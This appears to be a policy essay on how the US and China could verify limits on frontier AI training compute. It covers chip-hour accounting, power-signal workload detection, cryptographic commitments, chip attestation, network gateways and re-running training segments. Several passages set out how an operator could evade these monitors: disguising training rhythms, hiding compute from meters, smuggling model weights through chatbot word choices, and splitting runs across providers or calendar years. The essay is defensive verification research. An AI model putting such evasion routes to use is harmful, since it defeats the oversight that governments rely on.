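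Daley presents this as a reference case and doesn't claim it could be implemented as it stands. It covers only two countries, but a real agreement would also need cooperation from others that host chips and cloud services. It also assumes that each government values advance warning about its rival more than the ability to surprise it. A government that expected a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sign, because advance notice would help its rival catch up.

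On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US-Chinese paper on how the two countries might verify AI commitments. The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. Daley's scheme seems to combine them. Its secretariat, which has the right to request inspections, provides oversight, its tamper-evident records go some way towards proof, and its chip inventories concern infrastructure. An ordinary cloud invoice fits best under oversight, because someone has to examine it and decide whether to believe the company that issued it.

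Shih and colleagues are more cautious than most of the treaty drafters. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

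## How could usage records show that no training run exceeded a limit?

Compute accounting is meant to show that a state had too little unaccounted-for chip time for a forbidden training run. An inspector can check this even though a run that never happened leaves no records. If the state has declared its chips and shown how it used nearly all their time, the remainder may be too little for such a run.

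### Closing the books on a data centre

The inspector multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period to get the available chip-hours. She subtracts those that the state has declared for a permitted use she could check, and those in which she can confirm that chips were idle or switched off. Then she works out whether the remaining chip-hours are enough for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise describe the operator's key argument as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

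*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which secure processors installed with the chips would produce a receipt for every job, and the FLOP on the receipts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity. Ordinary customer records fall far short of this standard.

Baker and colleagues considered accounting for AI's other inputs, such as data, algorithms, electricity and water. Data and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up hardly any physical space, and electricity and water have too many other uses. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, are specialised and fill large buildings. An inspector could count chip-hours without relying on the bills, for example by putting electricity meters on the servers and using cameras to reveal tampering.

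### How much time a forbidden run needs

To compare chip-hours with a training limit, the inspector has to convert them into FLOP:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Take a data centre with 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. If they achieve 40 per cent of that for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they deliver

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

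A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3.2 per cent of the available chip time, which is 3,200 chips for all 90 days or all the chips for just under three days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 0.3 per cent, which is 320 chips for 90 days or all the chips for seven hours. To rule out such runs, the inspector has to account for more than 96.8 per cent of the chip time under the higher limit and more than 99.7 per cent under the lower one.

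Suppose an inspector can confirm the declared use of 90 per cent of the chip-hours, and concludes from repair logs and power readings that the chips were idle for another 8 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent could have delivered about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That amount would satisfy her under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but under a limit of 10^24 it leaves room for about six violations.

Scher and colleagues, who propose the limit of 10^24 FLOP, would also forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. The example data centre could perform that much computation in about 42 minutes. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the inspector could skip the accounting for these 90 days, because the data centre would need more than nine months to reach the limit even if it did nothing else.

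The required precision also depends on how many chips the state has. With a million chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take only 0.3 per cent of the time. Small amounts of unexplained time also add up, because a developer can save an unfinished model and continue training it later. If 1 per cent of the time went unexplained every quarter, a developer could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP at the example data centre in about ten months. The inspector would have to keep a running total of unexplained time, and combine the totals from different sites if a developer could train across them.

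A run of 10^25 FLOP on 3,200 chips is just about large enough for the methods of Baker and colleagues, but a run of 10^24 FLOP on 320 chips is too small. They warn that it may be hard to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation. Compute accounting therefore looks plausible at the higher limit and very demanding at the lower one, even if no one tries to cheat.

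### An error of one percentage point

The 40 per cent in the example is an assumption. According to Baker and colleagues, chips achieve anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their peak performance, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the engineering. About 50 per cent is common in training. The table shows how the assumption changes the result for 100,000 chips over 90 days.

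| Share of peak achieved | Total FLOP | Time needed for 10^25 FLOP | Time needed for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 90% | 7.0 × 10^26 | 1.4% | 0.14% |

The inspector can judge unexplained time cautiously by assuming that a cheat would use it very efficiently. If she assumes 90 per cent of peak performance, she could accept just under 1.4 per cent of the time being unexplained under the higher limit.

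It is harder to rule out a forbidden run during the time that the state has explained. Suppose the state declares permitted work totalling 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the inspector is satisfied that the work is real. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, this work fills the 90 days. But if the engineers actually achieved 41.3 per cent, they had 3.2 per cent of the time left, enough for a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, 40.13 per cent would have been enough. The bills wouldn't reveal the spare time, because they would show customers renting every chip throughout.

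If she assumed 50 per cent for the declared work as well, an honest operator whose chips achieved 40 per cent could account for only 80 per cent of its chip time, and would seem to have had room for almost eight runs of 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what each kind of work can achieve in practice, and helping operators to reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology, though they expect the efficiency gains to be limited. The United States seems unlikely to send engineers to make Chinese data centres more efficient.

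Repeated calculations cause a similar problem. During training, chips often recalculate results because storing them would take too much memory. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, so the chips do a third more work than the model requires. A developer that declared a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore claim that another 2 × 10^25 FLOP were repeats when it had used them for another model. A treaty could cap the repeats or ban them, but Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training substantially less efficient.

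### Telling training from other work

Scher and Thiergart describe partial re-running, a way to confirm that a declared training run was real. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. A verifier then repeats short stretches of the run in a data centre that both sides trust and compares the results. The developer, not the cloud provider, would have to supply the material. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and think that in some futures a state might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

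The inspector may avoid some of this intrusion when the limit is on training. Baker and colleagues point out that she doesn't have to verify the details of other uses if she can establish how much compute went into training. If she could reliably recognise chips that were serving a chatbot, she could subtract their hours from the total without seeing the model or the users' messages.

Billing hours can't show that no training run exceeded a limit, because an hour of training and an hour of serving a chatbot count the same. A customer who rents 20,000 chips for a chatbot could move 3,200 of them to training without changing the number of hours on the invoice.

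Measurements taken from outside the chips carry more information. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. A chatbot's power use is less regular because requests arrive at different times. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably distinguish the two well enough using data already available to them.

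Researchers have since tested this on real chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software separated training from the other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used more than 100 hours of readings that chips routinely report about themselves, and reached about 98 per cent accuracy.

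Inspectors might be able to measure only the power supply of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated that case and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The method detects a regular rhythm in power use, so it also flags other work with a similar rhythm, and nobody has yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre.

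These error rates matter when the limit is a few per cent of the total. If software mistook 3 per cent of chatbot time for training, the example data centre would appear to have done about 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training that never took place. An inspector with a long series of measurements could dismiss many of the false alarms, because random errors would be scattered while a real run would keep showing up for weeks.

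The line between training and running a model is also hard to define, because developers increasingly use finished models to write training material for new ones. A sensor would classify this work as running a model, although it is part of making another. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction too coarse for most of the rules they study. It is still useful for a simple cap on training compute, provided the treaty specifies whether such work counts as training.

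### An operator who wants to mislead

A state might redesign its training to fool a sensor, which a merely careless company would not do. Scher and Thiergart think many outside measurements would be easy to defeat, for instance by making training 20 per cent slower so that it resembles other work. A state could accept the delay, since the forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP in the example would take about 4 per cent of the available time instead of 3.2.

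Gargiulo and Kulp also tested their detector on disguised training, as did Rahman and Tajdari. Both detectors caught most of it, but did worse against some disguises they had not been trained to recognise. In the worst cases, detection fell to 43 per cent for Rahman and Tajdari's software and 48 per cent for Gargiulo and Kulp's, although a second test brought Gargiulo and Kulp's back to at least 98 per cent. A state could try out disguises in private until one worked, and the inspector might never see the one it chose. The operator can also falsify readings from the chips themselves, so the inspector would need measurements from a device she could trust.

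Even with an accurate electricity meter, a data centre could hide a lot of computation. The energy a chip needs for one operation varies with the number format and the data, so the same electricity use is compatible with very different amounts of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on one type of Nvidia chip to estimate how much computation could be hidden from a meter. With the meter readings and the declared number format known, it was a large part of the machine's capacity. Under many extra conditions, some of which no inspector can meet today, it was still about 6 per cent of peak capacity. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take only 1.3 per cent of the example data centre's peak capacity, so it could fit within that 6 per cent.

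In the simulations of a whole data centre, however, a day of monitoring detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the strongest disguise. Small-scale training trials suggested that this disguise would also require roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model. A developer who wanted the equivalent of an ordinary run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 6 to 12 per cent of the example data centre's time, which would be much harder to hide in the usage records.

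Scher and Thiergart suggest a more demanding check, in which an inspector would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record their pattern of power use. The inspector would later investigate any departure from that pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a version of this method on one H200. The method detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

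That is an impressive result for one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate. If the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was making the original recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. The inspector would also need a new recording whenever the operator changed its software significantly, which AI companies do often.

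Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting what the chips can do. The operator would divide them into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check the network equipment without reading any code. At 40 per cent of peak, a group of 128 H100s alone would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so its hours would hardly matter under that limit, but it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. The restriction would also hamper permitted services that handle a lot of images or video, and it would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

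## How could a foreign inspector tell that a record is genuine?

Compute accounting starts from figures that the operator supplies, so a foreign inspector needs some reason to believe them. Cryptography can provide some of the evidence at very little expense, but the rest has to come from something physical, such as the chips, the cables or the electricity supply.

### One record, four questions

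Suppose a provider hands over this invented entry for the example run:

> Entry 4817. Customer C-209. 20,000 H100s, hall 3. 1 March to 26 May. 41.76 million chip-hours.

The inspector would want to know whether the record came from the provider, whether it was true when the provider wrote it, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether the provider has handed over all its other records.

A digital signature shows where the entry came from. The provider keeps a secret key, a very long number, and publishes a matching public key. Software calculates the signature from the secret key and the entry's text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If a ministry passing on the file changed a figure from 20,000 to 2,000, the check would fail. The inspector still has to trust that the public key she received is the provider's and that nobody has stolen the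 secret key.

A provider can rewrite an entry, put the old date on it and sign it again. To rule this out, it has to submit a hash commitment early, before it has a reason to change the entry. This is a short code computed from the entry that fixes its content without revealing it. With a common type of hash function, the code is 64 characters long whatever the length of the text, and changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different code. If the inspector receives the code on 27 May and the entry a year later, she can recompute the code and check that the two match. A code submitted after she had started asking about the entry would prove much less, because the provider could have altered the entry first.

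A hash hides an entry only if nobody can guess the entry. Suppose an entry lists one of 10,000 possible customers, up to 50,000 chips, and start and end dates within a single year, and the inspector can work out the rest. There are then fewer than 10^14 possible entries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) takes the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip, 2 × 10^14 hashes per second, as a worst case. Such a chip would try every possibility in under a second. The provider therefore has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and disclose that number when it discloses the entry.

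An inspector can't use the signature or the hash to tell whether the records are complete or true. The signature would be valid and the hash would match even if the provider had left a second rental out of its files, or had recorded 20,000 chips from the start when customer C-209 used 25,000.

### Committing now and revealing later

A provider can keep its records in an append-only log, from which it cannot remove an entry without leaving a trace. Each day it sends the inspector a commitment, a code computed from the new entries and the previous day's commitment. If the provider later deletes an entry from March, the recomputed commitments from that day onwards will not match the ones the inspector already has. She should also compare her commitments with those other parties received, because the provider could otherwise keep a different log for each of them. These checks cannot detect an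 entry that the provider never made.

Arms control negotiators have a similar problem with secret sites. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) uses North Korea as its main case. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea could fear that the declaration would become a list of targets if the talks failed. Under the paper's proposal, North Korea would write the whole declaration at the start but hand over only a cryptographic commitment to it. It would then reveal the sites a few at a time as the talks advanced, and inspectors would compare each site with its entry.

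Philippe and colleagues use a Merkle tree, because checking a single hash of the whole file would require the whole file. The method hashes each entry into its own code, joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one code remains. North Korea would hand over that last code. To prove later that a particular site was in the declaration, it would reveal the site's entry and the few other codes needed to recalculate the last one.

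The tree has an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map of North Korea, even where there is nothing to declare. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to reveal the entry it had committed to for that point. A site missing from the declaration would trigger a special inspection.

The same idea would work for chips. A data centre with 50,000 chips could commit to one entry per chip for each day of a 90-day quarter, or 4.5 million entries. Proving any one of them would take only 23 other codes, less than a kilobyte of data. An inspector could read the serial number on a chip, pick a day and ask for the entry. If the entry listed the chip as idle, she could compare that with a power reading. A chip without an entry would itself be a breach. This would largely settle whether the records are complete for the chips she knows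 about, but not for chips in a hidden building.

The inspector should choose the entries herself. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would increase confidence, although North Korea might prefer to begin with its least sensitive sites. She can also give the provider a random number to include in its commitment, which proves that it made the commitment after receiving the number.

Both sides also have to trust the hash function. If someone finds a way to produce two texts with the same code, a provider could prepare two versions of an entry and choose between them later. Researchers have produced such pairs for SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose a function it trusts and that the two sides combine them, so that the result is secure if either function is.

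Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for warheads. North Korea would freeze its stocks during the talks, so a late disclosure would still be accurate. The example training run takes only 87 days, so if the provider opens its entries after a year, the inspector may get strong proof that someone trained a forbidden model, but only after the model is in use.

Researchers have continued to develop the idea for nuclear weapons. Glaser (2021), in *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, illustrated it with a declaration in which items appear only as codes until the state reveals the entries for one site. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" for tracking warheads without intrusive inspections. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pairs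 protected declarations with satellite monitoring, so that a state could show that some of its missile silos were empty. The satellites matter because a commitment can show only that a state hasn't changed its declaration, not that the declaration was true. No treaty in force appears to use such an escrow.

### Evidence from the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a way to connect a developer's account of its training to the chips that did it, and many later proposals build on this design. During training, each chip holds some of the model's parameters in its memory. The chip's built-in software, or firmware, would interrupt the work at random moments, hash those parameters and store the hash where the chip's owner could not change it. The moments would be random because an owner who knew when the next interruption was due could swap in harmless parameters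 just beforehand. The owner would keep the parameters and a transcript of the run, consisting of the settings, the data in order and saved copies of the model.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or have them brought to a neutral site. They would check the serial numbers, copy the stored codes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to produce a transcript that explained each code.

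Shavit calculates that with 100,000 H100s, checking 771 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip stores a code every ten days on average and that the developer continues the run to twice the limit, since a code stored before the run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many checks.

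The inspector could make fewer visits if chips reported reliably from a distance. The H100 can already produce attestations, which are signed statements by a chip or device about its own state or activity. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100's security depends on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can then issue signed reports. Such a report could show that a particular H100 was running approved firmware on 3 March, but not who was renting the chip or how large a training run it was contributing to, unless the firmware also recorded those details.

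Ansari also reports that these protections did not yet cover work spread over several chips, which would leave out any large training run. That may be out of date, because he relies on an earlier paper that expected Nvidia to add that coverage in its next generation of chips.

Relying on attestation means trusting the company that made the chip, since that company installs the keys and writes the firmware. Shavit warns that the chipmaker could collude with the chip's owner to build in a secret way to switch off the logging. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would depend on Nvidia, a company under American law. An American inspector would have the same problem with Chinese chips in China. If a Chinese operator used Nvidia chips, Nvidia would have no obvious reason to help it cheat, but China might suspect that the firmware sends secrets to Washington.

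Shavit recommends that chipmakers use published designs for the security components, so that rival governments can look for hidden weaknesses. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to adopt one such design, called Caliptra. The inspector would still need to know that the actual chip matches the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of chip manufacturing which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

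The chip's owner could also tamper with it. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. He keeps the physical inspections because most such attacks would damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide.

### Cables and power meters

Cankaya and colleagues want to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. In their design, all data entering or leaving a data centre would pass through a gateway device, which would hash it and send the inspector only the hashes. The operator would have to keep the data, because the inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a protected facility and rerun the computation behind it. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false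 record with 96 per cent probability, however many records there were.

Each side would rely on its own components in the gateway and watch the other side's through optical splitters, simple parts that copy the light in a fibre. The operator could then confirm that the inspector received only hashes, and the inspector could confirm that the operator had not changed them. The gateway would also have to stop hidden messages, so it would release data on a fixed schedule and overwrite unused or freely chosen technical fields, where necessary with random numbers that the two sides generate together.

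Nobody has built this device, but Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that 100,000 chips serving a chatbot could send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times that rate. Most of the parts exist, and the German stock exchange uses similar taps to monitor trades. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the hard disks to store a year of outgoing data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre with 100,000 chips.

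The largest known leak is in the chatbot's answers, where an operator could hide a message in the choice between equally plausible words. Repeating the computation would not catch everything hidden this way. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in less than three days.

A training limit poses a more basic difficulty, because a training run can take place almost entirely inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, but would not directly prevent the work. Guards would also have to make sure data had no other way out, since one unmonitored cable or radio transmitter would defeat the gateway. Taps on the cables between chips would monitor the training more directly, but Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show from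 that traffic that the chips did only the declared work.

Power sensors require less access. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them use up to about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the provider's log lists them as idle while the meter for their hall shows 12 megawatts, the log is almost certainly false. The inspector has to trust whoever made and installed the meter and know that no second cable supplies the hall. A meter is good for exposing false claims that chips were idle, but the tests with disguised training showed that it is much less reliable for establishing what busy chips were doing.

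### Repeating samples of the work

The inspector can check whether busy chips did the declared work by having a sample of it repeated. Scher and Thiergart's partial re-running comes from Shavit, who adapted "proof of learning", a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021. Jia and colleagues intended it to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves.

In Shavit's version, the developer first hands over hashes of its transcript, so it cannot swap in a different one later. A trusted cluster with no outside connection then repeats the chosen segments of the training run. The inspector learns whether the results match but never sees the data.

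Take the earlier data centre with 100,000 H100s, where a run of 10^25 FLOP would need 3.2 per cent of the chip time. If the operator covered that time with invented work, the inspector would need 93 randomly chosen segments for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one invented one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 935. (This assumes that all segments represent the same amount of chip time.)

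The developer must not know in advance which segments of the training run the inspector will check. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific research, has the developer post a commitment to its saved models on a shared ledger after each full pass through the training data. A number that did not exist until then, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments to check. The developer keeps those and deletes the rest, which saves much storage. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so a treaty would need shorter intervals between commitments.

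Selecting a forged segment for testing helps only if the test reveals the forgery. Tiny hardware differences add up, so rerunning even a genuine segment doesn't reproduce it exactly, and the test has to tolerate some deviation. Researchers have already forged transcripts that passed the original version of proof of learning. Shavit expects a state to be harder to stop, because it knows the true transcript and might use more computing power on a forgery than on the training itself.

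A developer could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Every segment would pass the test, even though the model's total training compute exceeded the limit. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random parameters that the inspector can reproduce. If the treaty allowed developers to continue training existing models, inspectors would instead have to add up the compute from all the stages.

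In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a working system that combines re-running with an append-only log. It makes a signed record of every training step and re-runs a random 1 per cent of them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected almost all changes to the training data that were big enough to matter. It slowed training of the largest model by at most 19 per cent.

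The example model has 500 billion parameters, 250 times as many as the largest model Liu and Sharma tried. Their system is also meant for checking claims in research papers. A scrambled program on the developer's own computer produces the signatures, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, imitate or alter it. That assumption may be safe for a researcher who wants a better score, but not for a state with an intelligence service. The system certifies only the run it is attached to, so a developer could train another model on other chips without it.

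In principle, a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly could replace much of this trust. *OVIG* (2026), which presents another system for checking training, describes such proofs as still resource-intensive and difficult to use for large models.

### What an inspector could use now

The table compares the methods as means of verifying a treaty. An ordinary commercial use may be much further along.

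| Method | Access needed | Readiness | Whom the inspector must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, hash commitments and logs | Codes at regular intervals, chosen entries later | Usable now | The provider, for complete and true entries |
| Chip attestation and stored snapshots | Signed reports, and physical access to a sample of chips | Needs research for treaty use, according to Ansari; Scher and Thiergart expect snapshots to take one to five years | The chipmaker, its suppliers and whoever approves the firmware |
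| Gateway on outside cables | Every outside connection, a guarded building and a protected facility for checks | Simulated, not built | Her own components, and whoever guards against other connections |
| Power sensors | The electricity supply of a hall or server | Usable now for large loads, according to Ansari; less ready for recognising AI work | Makers and installers of the meters |
| Re-running samples | The developer's code, data and saved models inside a trusted cluster | Tested on small models; needs research for treaty use | Makers and guards of the cluster, including its chipmaker |

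Ansari finds that the methods most needed for treaty verification are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering of computation, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, an inspector could rely on such meters in about 2032 at the earliest. Physical inspection is technically possible today, but it requires many staff and shows only what is there on the day of the visit.

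Providers and developers could start lodging commitments much sooner. Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs. The hashes would not prove that a company had trained nothing else. But if the company kept the transcripts, inspectors could test them years later, once there was a cluster that both sides trusted.

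## Should states exchange national totals or records of individual customers?

States would have to agree on how much of a provider's records may leave the country. A government could hand over a single national total for AI training, every customer's complete file, or something in between. More detail makes a forbidden training run harder to hide, but also reveals more to rivals about the country's companies and armed forces. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this the transparency-security trade-off and describes it as the central political problem for some AI agreements.

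### Four levels of detail

The table sets out the main options, assuming that the figures are true.

| What the state hands over | Violations an inspector could detect | What else she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| One national total | More training than the declared chips could have done, which suggests hidden chips | The overall scale of the country's AI training |
| Totals per data centre | A site whose chips or power use don't fit its declared total | Where the chips are and how busy they are |
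| Entries per training run, with coded customer names | A single run above the limit, or several parts of one run under the same code | The number, size and timing of projects |
| Full customer files | Front companies and false statements of purpose | Names, owners, payments and log-in addresses |

A national total can be enough for a small country. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A state with 5,000 of them could therefore perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, too few to break a limit of 10^26 however its customers divided up the chips. The same is true up to about 8,000 chips, provided that no run continues from one year to the next or also uses chips abroad. The United States and China have so many more chips that their totals would be many times the limit even if every run were legal.

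If states exchange totals for each data centre, an inspector can compare each figure with something physical, such as the number of chips in the building. The parties would have to decide which sites are too small to declare. Scher and Thiergart consider leaving out data centres with few AI chips, but warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They conclude that even relatively small data centres may need monitoring.

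Coded names protect small customers better than large ones. Very few companies can rent 60,000 H100s, and anyone who follows the industry could probably identify some of them from when they release new models.

### One run, four providers

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer wants to train the example model on 40 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer sets up four companies, and each rents 10,000 H100s for 87 days from a different provider. At 40 per cent of peak speed, each provider supplies 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the limit.

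If the country has a million H100s, the run occupies 4 per cent of them. If four unrelated developers had instead rented the same chips and each trained a separate model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, their training would have been legal, but the totals for the country and for every data centre would have been the same. Even with perfectly accurate totals, an inspector could not distinguish the two cases.

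The coded entries would reveal the connection only if all four had the same code. If each provider invented its own codes, or if each company received a separate code, the four codes would differ. Someone, most likely a national registry, would have to issue one code per beneficial owner for all providers to use. The random numbers that protect hash commitments from guessing would give the same owner a different code at each provider, which would hide the connection.

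With a common code, the four entries add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That total justifies questions but doesn't prove a violation, since the owner may have trained four separate models. Egan and Heim also note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself, because developers refine their models repeatedly. An honest developer with a final run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore show a total of up to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

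The inspector could check whether the four jobs were really one training run by looking at the traffic between them. In a run divided this way, each cluster trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the text, and the clusters regularly combine their results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that newer methods often reduce this traffic by a factor of as much as 500. Start-ups had used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. The clusters training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

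The example model is 50 times as large, with 500 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters would fill about a terabyte, so a cluster that sent them all every 38 minutes would average about 3.5 gigabits per second. That would stand out in a provider's traffic records. Kryś and colleagues think the volume of data and the internet addresses at the other end might expose a divided run, but that finding one will be hard unless providers share information. The developer could also reduce the traffic by compressing the data or synchronising less often.

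Heim and colleagues say that if one provider owned all four clusters, it could spot the pattern fairly easily. They expect the problem to get worse if training runs keep growing, since developers may then need more providers.

A developer could also use the four providers one after another, as in the earlier example with two. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this the most straightforward form of evasion because the training itself hardly changes. The partly trained model would move between providers three times. Four stages of 87 days would take 348 days, and if the developer started in July, roughly half of the computation would fall in each calendar year. The customer's annual totals would then stay below the limit even with a common code.

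Seferis and Fist assume that a developer won't want to spend more than about 18 months on training. They consider detection good enough if it forces cheats to take three years or longer, because other developers will have overtaken them by then. On that assumption, an inspector should add up each owner's compute over any 18-month period, regardless of calendar year.

She would also need reports on jobs well below the limit. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can handle the largest training runs. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP among nine of them, at least one would have to supply more than 10^25 FLOP. If providers had to report jobs above a tenth of the limit, at least one part of the run would therefore appear in the reports, but a developer who divided the run unevenly could keep most of the other parts out.

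### When the providers are in two countries

If two of the four providers are in one country and two are in another, each country's regulator links the two entries it has and finds an owner who used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is allowed. Both governments can submit accurate declarations and still miss the violation, because detecting it requires someone to see all four entries.

Seferis and Fist want providers to report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. They consider this technically easy because providers already collect the information. They think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to set up an international regulator and a standard procedure. They also suggest providers could start exchanging information before such a body exists.

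Calling the identifiers "easy" seems optimistic, since the two countries' company registers may use different alphabets. Banks and securities dealers already use an international 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, but it identifies companies, and one person can own many of them. The US government would also have to require American cloud providers to verify their customers before it could issue reliable codes for its own developers. Providers still had no such duty in June, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026).

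### What three treaties made states declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, combines two of these levels. Some chemicals that can go into weapons also have civilian uses, so the treaty lets companies make them but requires governments to account for them. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the rules for one group of these chemicals, called Schedule 2.

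Each year, states declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons how much of each Schedule 2 chemical they produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with the trade figures broken down by country. The organisation's secretariat can then compare one country's exports with another's imports. A compute treaty could similarly require states to declare how much computing their providers rented to customers in each foreign country.

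A state must also declare every plant site that handles more than a set amount, from 1 kilogram for the most dangerous chemicals on the list to 1 tonne for others. The declaration gives the site's owner, address, production capacity, quantities and purposes. For domestic sales, it gives the type of buyer, such as a trader or another manufacturer, but not the buyer's name. The rules were stricter for exports to countries outside the treaty. For the first three years, exporting states had to obtain a certificate with the names and addresses of the end users, and after that the treaty banned these exports. States could likewise forbid their providers to rent large clusters to customers from countries outside an AI agreement, and forbid their developers to rent them in those countries.

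Sites become subject to inspection at ten times the declaration threshold. The secretariat gives at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors may visit the same site at most twice a year and may normally stay for up to 96 hours. They check records to see that production matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemical, and they take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Other governments can ask the secretariat for the names and addresses of the declared sites and the chemicals involved, but the annex doesn't entitle them to the current quantities.

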